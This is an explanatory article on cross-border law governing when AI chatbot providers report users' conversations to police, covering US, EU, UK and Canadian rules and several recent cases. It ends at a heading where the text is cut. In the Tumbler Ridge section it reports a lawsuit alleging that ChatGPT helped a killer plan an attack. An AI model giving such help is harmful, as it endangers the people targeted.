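# Conflicting duties to disclose and to protect user data across jurisdictions: AI chatbot providers, police and privacy law

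## Who can see a chatbot conversation, and how it reaches the police

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on servers that their makers control, and the makers keep records of what people type. Occasionally a user describes a plan to kill someone or writes a threat in anger. The provider, the company that runs the service, then has to decide whether to tell the police and, because it serves users in many countries from one system, which police to tell. Some governments expect a warning when a conversation suggests that lives are at risk. Data protection law, especially in the European Union, limits what data a provider may share and how long it may keep them. Some governments would use the same reporting channel to find their critics. The conflict drew wide attention in 2026, after a mass shooting in Canada by a person whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had closed months earlier.

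### What a provider keeps

Chatbot providers hold more than the text of conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI listed what its users, then 800 million a week, entrust to it: conversations, files, credentials, memories (details carried over from one chat to the next), searches and payment information. Providers also hold technical records, such as times of use and the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Any stored record of this kind is called a log. Lawyers distinguish content (what the user and the chatbot wrote) from non-content data (account details, addresses and times). Police generally want both, since content may reveal an intention and non-content data helps them find the person.

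Chatbot providers scan conversations automatically and their staff can read them, according to company documents reviewed in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026). *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) argues that people speak to chatbots as they once spoke only to a doctor, a lawyer or a diary, yet the law treats these conversations as ordinary business records, without the protection given to a medical consultation. The argument rests mainly on US law, and European users have data protection rights that Americans lack. In both places, however, the memory and logging that make a chatbot more useful also leave a record that someone else can search, demand or steal. The exception is a service whose provider cannot access the conversations, such as the WhatsApp mode for talking to Meta's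 AI that Meta launched in May 2026.

### Why several countries' laws apply at once

Five places can matter to a single conversation: where the user is, where the company they have a contract with is registered, where the servers are, where the staff who review alarming chats work, and where the police have authority. These can be in different countries. A user in Lyon has a contract with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, whose parent company is in San Francisco, and the chat could be stored on either continent. MyCow's *OpenAI va proposer aux Européens de stocker leurs données dans l'Union Européenne*, a news report on a language-learning site, describes OpenAI's offer to let some European customers store their data in the EU instead of in the United States or elsewhere.

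Whether a chat log still exists can depend on the user's location. In a copyright suit brought by the New York Times, a US court put OpenAI under a preservation order, which required it to keep data it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's general duty to keep storing conversations ended on 26 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the newspaper still wanted a set of data from April to September kept, but the company no longer had to hold any conversation from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

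A South Korean case from late 2026 shows how a chatbot message can pass through several organisations before it reaches local police. On 24 November a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, lost patience with Claude's answers and wrote that he would blow up the headquarters of its maker, Anthropic, and send explosives by courier. Anthropic passed the chat and his user information to the FBI, the FBI told South Korea's National Police Agency, and Korean officers traced him through his IP address. This sequence comes from 凤凰网's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Police searched his home on 2 December, found nothing hazardous and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). A tactical unit had stood by, though the man had apparently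 been joking.

Eight days passed between the threat and the search, which is slow if anyone believed a bomb was on its way. Anthropic was both the target of the threat and the company deciding whether to report it. Korean police made none of the early decisions. Anthropic, in California, chose to report a man in South Korea, and an American agency chose to forward the report.

### Four routes to the police

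Conversations reach the police in four main ways. They differ in who moves first and in how much choice the law leaves the provider.

| Route | Who acts first | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive referral: the provider reports a conversation that nobody asked for | The provider | US law permits it in an emergency; EU data protection law forbids it unless the provider has a recognised legal ground |
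| Emergency request: police ask for data without a court order because life is in danger | The police | US law permits the provider to answer and does not oblige it to |
| Compelled disclosure: a warrant, subpoena or court order demands the data | A court or public authority | The law of the issuing country obliges the provider; another country's law may forbid the same handover |
| Mandatory report: a statute requires the provider to report certain material | The provider, once it knows of the material | The law obliges it, as US law does for child sexual abuse material |

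Proactive referral is the route at the centre of the dispute. Cheon and colleagues break it into five stages. A user writes to the chatbot. An automated system scans the text and flags it. A member of staff reads the flagged conversation and decides whether it is serious enough to report. The company then sends all or part of it to the police, possibly with account details. Finally, police and prosecutors may use what they received as evidence. The purpose shifts from answering the user to detecting danger, then to preventing harm, and then to punishment. They therefore want a separate justification for each step, because a report that was right to make to stop an attack does not by itself entitle a prosecutor to use the same conversation to build a case.

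Police who seek data through a warrant or an emergency request already suspect someone, whereas in a referral the provider's own scanning produces the suspicion, by criteria that outsiders cannot check. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large US companies, and none of the companies disclosed the specific facts that lead to a referral or whether they inform the user afterwards. The companies may well have more exact internal rules, since the study covered only published policy. Some providers also send alerts to a guardian, a contact whom the user has named or a crisis service. The study does not cover these alerts, which mainly lead to care.

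In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute written with services like email in mind, lets a provider voluntarily give data to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Whether the act covers chatbot prompts is unsettled. Surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue from the legislative history that it does, in a paper described by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026).

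In an emergency request, an officer contacts the provider, rather than the provider contacting the police. The provider has to judge quickly whether the danger is real and whether the person asking is a police officer, and it may refuse the request.

A provider can contest a compelled disclosure order in court, but it cannot decline to comply. In one early American case, investigators from the Department of Homeland Security were pursuing the administrator of a darknet site. The suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and revealed some of his prompts, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The investigators did not know his name, so they ordered OpenAI to produce the user's other conversations along with names, addresses and payment data, as heise online's *Precedent* reported. This reverses the usual order of a search, because police start from a text and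 look for its author. Stanford CIS (2025) judged the warrant properly limited, since it sought only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. A demand for everyone who had ever asked about a certain street address would be much broader.

Courts also order disclosure to private parties. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in the copyright litigation twenty million conversations, nearly all of them by people not involved in the suit. Christakis records that the demand grew within three months to more than a hundred million, with identifying details removed. Chatbot conversations are also used as evidence. 凤凰网 cites a Washington Post count of at least twelve American criminal and civil cases in two years that involved chatbot transcripts.

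Providers have the least discretion when a report is mandatory. US federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that forwards the reports it receives to the police. The duty applies whether or not a child is in immediate danger, but it does not cover threats of violence.

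### Tumbler Ridge, Strasbourg and Florida

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account whose owner had been using it for conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026 the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI later apologised. The mother of one victim has sued the company in the province's Supreme Court. Besides the failure to warn, she alleges that ChatGPT gave the killer information, guidance and assistance in planning the attack, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. The suspension shows that OpenAI's staff or systems had flagged the conversations as serious enough to act on, but closing an account does not alert anyone who could visit the person, speak to the family or check for guns. The killings came about eight months after the suspension, so it is hard to say whether an emergency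 rule based on immediate danger would have applied in June.

On 3 April 2026 the RAID, a tactical unit of the French national police, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg over questions he had put to ChatGPT. He had asked how to obtain a firearm to kill an agent of the CIA, the Mossad or the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service. The FBI had alerted the French authorities through Pharos, the state portal for reporting illegal online content. Police searched his home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing more than ask an AI questions. The man had a history of psychiatric trouble and was hospitalised against his will after his release from custody.

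Accounts differ on how the FBI learned of the conversation. Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, says the bureau detected it directly. Christakis classes the case as one in which a provider refers a conversation to the police, which would mean that OpenAI alerted the FBI. His version is more likely, because the FBI has no publicly known means of watching ChatGPT conversations as people type them, and OpenAI states that in very rare cases of serious and imminent danger it may escalate a conversation to human reviewers or to law enforcement. That is an inference from how the system works, and a statement from OpenAI or the Strasbourg prosecutor would settle it. If OpenAI volunteered the data, the legal question is whether its decision complied with European data protection law, but if the FBI obtained the data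 by some other means, the question is one of American surveillance.

Someone judged the Strasbourg man ill enough for compulsory treatment, although what he had written was of no use for a criminal case. It would therefore be too simple to call him a false positive, meaning a person whom a system or a reviewer wrongly reports as dangerous.

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. By 30 September she faced a felony charge under Florida's law on written and electronic threats, with an arraignment set for 2 November. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from the sheriff's account,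 that she later said she used AI like a diary. Anthropic's privacy policy allows this kind of disclosure where the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Because it includes property, the policy is broader than the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, which covers only death and serious physical injury.

The Florida charge raises the question of whether a message to a chatbot can be a criminal threat. The statute, as quoted in WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022), covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A diary kept in a drawer would hardly qualify, but a message to a chatbot might, because the provider's staff can read it. On that reading, the provider's safety review helps to make the message a crime. Three legal experts whom WINK News consulted about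 an earlier arrest of a child by the same sheriff's office thought the statute was badly drafted and lacked adequate constitutional safeguards.

Some referrals rest on more than a line or two of chat. In August 2026 OpenAI reported another Florida user to the FBI after he repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend, and police arrested him. This account comes from the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. The entry calls it only plausible that the report prevented harm.

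A provider cannot solve this problem by choosing a better threshold for reporting users to police. A lower threshold might have alerted Canadian police to the Tumbler Ridge account, but it would also send more armed officers to people who had only typed something alarming. The provider also cannot set one threshold for all its users, because both the consequences of a report and its legality depend on where the user lives. Violent messages led to a felony charge in Florida, a psychiatric ward in France and a closed case in South Korea.

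## What the law says about emergency disclosure in four jurisdictions

### United States: the good-faith test

The Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. *§ 2702*) forbids companies that offer the public an electronic communication service, or remote storage and computing, from disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone or their account records to a government body. Two of its exceptions, subsection (b)(8) for contents and (c)(4) for records, apply when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. These exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it, so a provider that reads a murder plan and does nothing has not broken this act, though a court might still find it negligent.

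The emergency exceptions of 2001 applied only if the provider "reasonably believes" that there was "immediate danger". Congress dropped both conditions for the contents of communications in 2002 and for records in 2006. An honest belief is now enough, even if it is mistaken. The danger need not be immediate, but the provider must believe that it requires disclosure "without delay". OpenAI's published standard of serious and imminent danger is stricter than the statute. If its staff had honestly believed in June 2025 that the owner of the Tumbler Ridge account was going to kill people, and that the authorities had to know at once, the act would have let them tell the FBI.

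The exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency", so it does not justify sending someone's whole chat history. The act does not require the provider to tell the user about the disclosure. Each year, the Attorney General must tell Congress how many accounts the Department of Justice has received emergency disclosures from, and summarise the basis for those where the investigation ended without charges. For chatbots, that summary would be the closest thing to an official record of false positives, but it leaves out disclosures made directly to state and local police.

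Three other exceptions could matter to a chatbot company. One lets a provider disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property, which fits the Namyangju threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters better than it fits a threat against a stranger. Another rests on the user's consent. A provider might argue that users consent when they accept a privacy policy, though a court may require more specific consent. The third lets a provider disclose contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that scans every conversation for threats would struggle to argue that it obtained the contents inadvertently.

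### Does the act cover chatbots at all?

In Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), the litigator Donovan Estrada expects courts to apply the act to chatbots, but he knows of no reported decision that squarely addresses the question. He draws an analogy to a 2010 decision in which a California federal court held that Facebook and MySpace were providers of an electronic communication service for unopened messages and of a remote computing service for opened ones. A chatbot company also transmits and stores what people type.

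In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) answers the objection that using a chatbot isn't communication because no person is on the other end. She points out that courts have accepted for more than twenty years that data exchanged between a browser and a website's server is electronic communication. Some have held that search queries are the contents of a communication. A prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query, and she thinks the chatbot's reply also counts as contents.

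She also finds a hint of the government's view in the Homeland Security warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify a darknet suspect. The agent's affidavit cited the act's rules on compelled disclosure, which makes sense only if the act covers OpenAI. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the paragraph from a template for email warrants. Panellists in a discussion summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought that many chatbots probably fall into both of the act's categories of provider.

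The best argument on the other side comes from the wording for remote computing services. The ban protects contents only if the provider holds them solely to give the customer storage or processing and has no authority to access them for any other purpose. Chatbot companies commonly use conversations to improve their models and search them for misuse. In Snap v. Superior Court (2024), a California appeal court held that Snap and Meta fall outside the act because they can use customers' information for their own business. The case arose from a murder prosecution in which the accused wanted social media records.

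That reasoning would exclude most chatbot companies too. EFF, a digital rights group, urged the California Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, and a critical essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, stresses that Congress defined providers broadly in 1986 so that the statute would not become outdated as technology changed. A chatbot that fails the other test might still count as an electronic communication service, but that category protects only contents in "electronic storage", which the act limits to temporary copies made in transmission and to backups, a poor fit for a chat history kept for years.

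If the Stored Communications Act does not apply to a provider, neither do its ban on disclosure and the exceptions to that ban, so the act would not stop the provider from volunteering a conversation to any police force, even without an emergency. The remaining limits would be the company's own privacy policy, state law and the law of other countries. Coverage also brings burdens, because, as *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) observes, the same definitions help determine the reach of American foreign-intelligence surveillance under Section 702 and of several international instruments on police access to data.

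### Why a warning about a foreigner may go to the FBI

The emergency exception allows disclosure to a "governmental entity". The U.S. Code's *§ 2711. Definitions for chapter* limits that term to departments and agencies of the United States, of a state or of a state's subdivisions. The definition therefore excludes foreign police such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the French national police, even though a 2006 amendment removed the words "Federal, State, or local" from the emergency exception.

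One exception names foreign governments, but it covers only orders issued under a special agreement with the United States. Congress provided for these agreements in response to what it called "potential conflicting legal obligations" in its 2018 findings, printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. So if a provider believes that someone in Lyon is about to be killed, the emergency exception lets it send the conversation to the FBI, which can alert the French authorities, but not directly to the police in Lyon.

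This reading fits the Namyangju case and, if OpenAI made the report, the Strasbourg one, but it does not explain everything. For account records, the act bars disclosure only to a governmental entity and expressly allows it to anyone else. Read literally, "anyone else" includes a foreign police force, so a provider could give it a user's name and IP address without any emergency, while the threatening message itself would have to go through the US government. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that difference. In Namyangju, the IP address led officers to the man.

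There are also simpler explanations for why providers went to the FBI. It was the natural place to report a threat against a San Francisco office, regardless of the statute. It has staff in many American embassies and knows whom to call abroad, which a company's night-shift reviewer may not. So although the definition gives a cautious lawyer good reason to send the text of a conversation to the FBI first, it is weak evidence that providers had no choice.

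### The one American duty to report

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, the federal criminal code, requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse as soon as reasonably possible after they have actual knowledge of it. A 2024 amendment extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors. The largest providers face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report and up to $1 million for a later one. Providers may also report an offence against a child that appears planned or imminent, but they do not have to.

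The section does not require anyone to search for such material, and a provider that never looks rarely has to report. Congress also allows the clearinghouse to pass these reports to foreign police forces that have an established relationship with American agencies, but there is no equivalent channel for threats to kill.

### European Union: finding a legal basis

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general emergency exception like the American one. It forbids a controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, to use them in any way without a legal basis from the list in Article 6. Passing a conversation to the police is a use. Three of the six bases could apply to a violent threat:

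- Article 6(1)(c) covers what the controller must do to comply with a legal obligation. The obligation has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, so a duty under American or Canadian law does not count.
- Article 6(1)(d) covers what is necessary to protect the vital interests of the user or of another person, in practice their life or physical safety.
- Article 6(1)(f) covers the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned outweigh them. The controller has to do this weighing itself and be able to defend it.

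Recital 50, a passage in the explanatory preamble, seems to settle the matter in favour of legitimate interests. Under the recital, a controller pursues a legitimate interest when it points out possible crimes or threats to public security and sends the relevant data to a competent authority in individual cases, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. On this text alone, a chatbot company could report a threat to the police after weighing the user's interests against the danger.

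The Court of Justice of the EU decided Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt in July 2023. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had prohibited Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites without their consent. Meta's justifications for the practice included sharing information with law enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute crime. The Court held that this purpose cannot in principle be a legitimate interest of a private operator like Meta, because it is unrelated to the company's economic and commercial activity. It could justify the processing only where a legal obligation made the processing objectively necessary. The Court also refused to let Meta rely on vital interests in an abstract and preventive way.

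One way to reconcile Recital 50 with the Court's ruling is to distinguish them by scale. The recital concerns a controller that comes across a particular crime, while the Court was dealing with a company that wanted to collect data about everyone, partly so that it could share it. The Court's words "in principle" and the recital's "individual cases" leave room for this reading. But the Court reasoned that catching criminals is not Meta's business, and that applies equally to a single report.

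Another answer is that the legal basis depends on whose interest is at stake. A company that reports a bomb threat against its own staff is protecting its business, so Anthropic could rely on Article 6(1)(f) to report the Namyangju message, but OpenAI could not rely on it to report a threat to a stranger in Strasbourg. This reading is consistent with the Court's reasoning but leaves the recital with very little effect. The strictest answer is that recitals cannot override the articles they introduce, and that the Court has now interpreted Article 6(1)(f). Recital 50 would then matter mainly for deciding whether a report is compatible with the company's original purpose in collecting the data.

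A provider does not need to win this argument when there is a concrete threat to life. Article 6(1)(d) is the safer ground, because the Court rejected vital interests as a general justification for mass processing but did not rule out relying on them in a particular emergency. The provision covers only danger to life or physical safety, so reports of fraud, drug dealing or a vague grudge would need a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that the Court has made hard to claim. It also cannot easily justify the scanning that finds the threat. The provider needs another basis for that, such as its interest in keeping its service safe and enforcing its terms.

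Articles 9 and 10 are harder to satisfy. Article 9 forbids using data that reveal someone's health, politics, religion or sex life, among other things, unless a further exception applies. People in crisis write about these subjects, and the Strasbourg man had a history of psychiatric trouble. The vital-interests exception in Article 9 is narrower than the one in Article 6, since it applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It therefore doesn't cover a lucid person planning a murder, who could consent but won't. The other plausible exception, substantial public interest, must be based on EU or national law.

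Article 10 allows private bodies to process data about criminal convictions and offences only where such a law authorises it, and does not make clear whether a suspicion about a future crime counts. A provider can reduce the risk by sending only the threat and the account details, though the threat and the illness sometimes appear in the same sentence.

Cheon and colleagues also cite Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Sending a referral that no person has reviewed would be hard to reconcile with this restriction. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sending a European's data to the FBI is also an international transfer, which is subject to separate rules.

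### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The position is different if the provider has a legal obligation to report, because the Court accepted that ground in the Meta case. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, creates such an obligation for hosting services. When a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned and provide all relevant information available. The state concerned can be the one where the suspected crime takes place, or where the suspect or the victim lives or is located. If the provider cannot tell which state is concerned, it must inform the police where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

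This threshold is lower than the American one. A suspicion is enough, and the crime must be likely but need not be imminent. The regulation's preamble states that the article does not give providers a legal basis for profiling users to find crimes, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor. The duty therefore begins once the company knows of something that raises a suspicion. The text does not specify whether an automated flag that no employee has read counts as knowledge.

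People disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the regulation defines as one that stores information provided by a user at that user's request. Those who think it isn't argue that people use a chatbot to get text, that the company's own model writes this text, and that the regulation was meant for intermediaries carrying other people's material. They see the saved conversation as a by-product.

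The case for treating chatbots as hosting services is at least as good as the case against. The definition does not require publication, and ordinary cloud storage is hosting even though only the customer sees the files. Users expect their chat history, uploads and saved details to be there when they return. The objection about the model's text matters little to Article 18 because a threat is normally in the prompt, which the user provides. The argument is weaker for temporary chats, which the user has asked the company not to save.

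The better reading, then, is that Article 18 covers a saved ChatGPT or Claude conversation, though no Court of Justice ruling confirms this. If that reading is correct, OpenAI would have had a duty in the Strasbourg case to report any suspicion that the man was likely to kill someone to the French authorities. A message to the FBI would not have fulfilled that duty, even if the FBI had passed it on to them the same day.

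Some national laws impose their own reporting duties. Section 138 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder, or of certain other serious crimes, while it can still be averted and fails to report it in time. Article 434-1 of the French Penal Code punishes failure to report a serious crime whose effects can still be prevented or limited. Either could provide the legal obligation that Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR requires. However, both were written with individuals in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to a review team in another country.

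### United Kingdom: no balancing needed

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds a legal basis called recognised legitimate interests. A controller using data for a purpose on a statutory list no longer has to weigh its interest against the rights of the person concerned, though the use must still be necessary. The change took effect in February 2026.

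Three items on the list are relevant to chatbots. The crime condition covers detecting, investigating and preventing crime, and catching or prosecuting offenders. The safeguarding condition covers protecting children, and adults at risk, from neglect or from physical, mental or emotional harm. The emergency condition uses the definition in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers events such as floods and epidemics that threaten serious damage across a region or the whole country. A man threatening his former girlfriend is not an emergency in that sense, so a provider would rely on the crime condition.

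This in effect reverses the Meta ruling for British users. The EU's Court of Justice called this interest foreign to a company's business, but Parliament has put it on a list of interests that need no further justification. The court's judgments since the end of 2020 do not bind British courts in any case.

The stricter rules for sensitive data still apply, but British law provides the authorisation that Articles 9 and 10 require. Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a company to process health or criminal-offence data without consent where this is necessary to prevent or detect an unlawful act and is in the substantial public interest, and where asking for consent would defeat the purpose. The act waives the usual paperwork for disclosure to a "competent authority", which means a British public body such as a police force. The waiver therefore does not cover a provider that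 sends the same data to the FBI.

None of this obliges a provider to report an ordinary threat of violence, but terrorism is the exception. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person commits an offence if they have information that they know or believe might help to prevent an act of terrorism and, without a reasonable excuse, do not tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable. The wording does not exclude an employee who reads flagged chats.

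### Canada: tell the police, then tell the user

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, lets a company disclose personal information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. This is broader than the American exception because it covers threats to health or security and allows disclosure to anyone who needs the information, including a parent, a school or a foreign police force.

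It also carries a condition that American law lacks. If the person concerned is alive, the company must tell them in writing, without delay, that it disclosed their information. This rule is sensible for a missing hiker but alarming when the person may be preparing to shoot someone, because the letter could arrive before the police do. Another exception requires no written notice. It lets a company give information to a government institution on its own initiative, but only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a breach of the law that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit.

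On the facts known so far, Canadian privacy law probably did not prevent OpenAI from calling the RCMP about the Tumbler Ridge account. The law's emergency exception does not require the threat to be immediate, but it also did not oblige OpenAI to call.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, responds in part to that case but would not create a duty to report. It would regulate social media and chatbots with a large number of users in Canada, at a threshold that regulations have yet to set. Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment.

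Section 58, on transparency, covers police notification. Each operator must submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish it. The plan must set out the criteria and processes, "if any", by which the operator decides whether to notify the RCMP or another police force. A company with no criteria could comply by reporting that it has none. The operator must also tell the Commission how many notifications it made, to which forces and in what circumstances, but the published version must omit the circumstances and anything else that could prejudice an investigation. The public would learn the policy and perhaps the totals, but not enough to judge whether the reports were well founded.

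Two other sections could bring the bill closer to a referral rule. Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when operators "should" notify the RCMP. The threshold is reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, which is much lower than the American standard of an emergency that cannot wait. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignored them before a killing would have difficulty defending that decision to a jury. Section 52 requires operators to take the measures set by regulation for users who express an intention to cause such harm. Its wording might allow a later regulation to make notification compulsory without a new act of Parliament. Under section 12, nothing in the act requires an operator to search for harmful content.

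Section 36 of the bill forbids a social media company to mention any report made to the police when it tells a user what it has done about a flagged post. The chatbot part has no such ban. Unless Parliament adds one, a chatbot company that relied on the emergency exception would still have to notify the user in writing.

Fines under Bill C-34 could reach 5 per cent of global revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Torys' summary, *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill is not law. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reported on 5 November that it was before the House of Commons heritage committee. A month later, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year.

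The minister, Marc Miller, invoked Tumbler Ridge before the committee, but debate has focused mostly on the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hate. The Senate has not yet considered the bill, and the Commission does not exist. In the debates that Geist followed, a Conservative member of Parliament cited a government estimate that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules.

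### What each jurisdiction obliges, permits and forbids

The table covers a provider acting on its own initiative, without a request or an order.

| | Obliges | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reporting apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking and enticement | Giving US authorities contents and records in a good-faith emergency; giving records to anyone who is not a US government body | Divulging contents outside the exceptions, which rules out using the emergency exception to send them straight to foreign police. Applies only if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots |
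| European Union | Reporting suspected threats to life or safety, if a chatbot is a hosting service; some national duties to report planned crimes | Disclosure necessary to protect life in a particular case | Disclosure without a legal basis; disclosure of health, political or similar data without a further exception; probably, routine crime reporting as a legitimate interest |
| United Kingdom | Telling the police of information that might help to prevent terrorism | Disclosure necessary to prevent or detect crime or to protect people at risk, without a balancing test | Disclosure of more than is necessary; disclosure of sensitive data without a statutory condition |
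| Canada, now | Written notice to the user after an emergency disclosure | Disclosure in an emergency threatening life, health or security; reports to government institutions about crimes, including those about to happen | Disclosure without consent outside the exceptions |
| Canada, if Bill C-34 passes unamended | Crisis intervention in the chat; a published plan with any criteria for notifying police | Notification of the RCMP, under non-binding guidelines | Publishing the circumstances of a notification |

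## The case for disclosure only on a government order, and how such orders cross borders

Emergency exceptions and reporting duties concern a provider that acts before anyone asks it to. Another view is that the provider should normally wait for a government order. A court or another public authority then decides when the police may read a conversation, under rules that the company and eventually the user can challenge, and the company does not look for suspects among its customers. Civil-liberties lawyers favour this because it puts a judge between the user and the police. Many investigators also favour it because they would rather have an order that a company must obey than make a request it can refuse.

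### Why wait for an order?

In America the civil-liberties argument starts from the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. EFF compares a chat log to a letter or an email, which the police may read only with a warrant. To get one, an officer must describe what the police are looking for and swear to facts that give a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. EFF wants AI companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying so the users can object too, and publish how many demands they receive. It expects that without this protection people would hold back from asking chatbots about abortion pills, protests or leaving an abusive partner, but it offers no measurements of that effect.

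EFF was writing about government demands, but its reasons also apply when companies volunteer information. The Fourth Amendment restrains the state. If a provider reads a conversation on its own initiative and sends it to the police, officers generally don't need a judge's approval to read what the provider's staff have already read. Nobody has sworn to any facts, and the company decides how much suspicion is enough. A warrant is based on an affidavit that a defence lawyer can challenge later.

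Investigators complain that voluntary cooperation varies from one company to the next. An order binds every company equally, and it gives the trial court a clear record of how the police got the evidence. When the European Commission proposed new cross-border orders in 2018, it estimated that more than half of criminal investigations involved a request for electronic evidence held in another country. Police and civil-liberties lawyers disagree mainly over who should sign an order. EFF insists on a judge, while police would often accept a prosecutor, or in an emergency a senior officer whose decision a court reviews afterwards.

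### What an American order can demand

The Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. § 2703) sets a different threshold for each kind of data. A subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, is enough for a name, address, payment details, session times and IP address. Other account records require a court order, for which the police must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records matter to an investigation. The contents of recent communications require a warrant.

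The statute protects older messages less than EFF would like, because police can obtain messages stored for more than 180 days with a subpoena or a court order. They must notify the customer, but a court can delay the notice. In 2010 a federal appeal court held in United States v. Warshak that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large companies have insisted on warrants for content ever since. Microsoft requires one, as does the policy for police requests that OpenAI (2026) publishes. Pfefferkorn found xAI's policy for its Grok chatbot more ambiguous, because it asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

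Police can stop a deletion without going to a judge. On a government request, the provider must preserve what it has on an account for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that these requests quietly override the delete button and temporary-chat settings that users rely on.

### Mutual legal assistance and its delays

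Outside the United States, the traditional way to get a conversation from an American company is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence under a treaty. For detectives in Lyon it works like this:

1. An investigating magistrate writes a request, and the French justice ministry sends it, with a translation, to the US Department of Justice.
2. Lawyers there check it against the treaty and American law, and may return it for more facts.
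3. A federal prosecutor asks an American judge for a warrant.
4. The judge grants it only if the request shows probable cause. That is an American standard, and it applies even if the crime, the victim and the suspect are all in Lyon.
5. The company gives the data to the American authorities, who forward what the warrant covers to France.

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the average wait at about ten months. That figure is old, but the steps have not changed. A government can also refuse to help. *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Department of Justice refused a French request for help investigating Elon Musk's social network X. The department objected that France was using its criminal law to regulate a forum for free expression, contrary to the First Amendment.

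When speech is a crime in one country and protected in another, a chatbot company would want a government, not its own reviewers, to decide whether to disclose it. The delay in getting an order therefore has some benefit, but an order that takes ten months is useless if someone is planning to kill.

### The CLOUD Act

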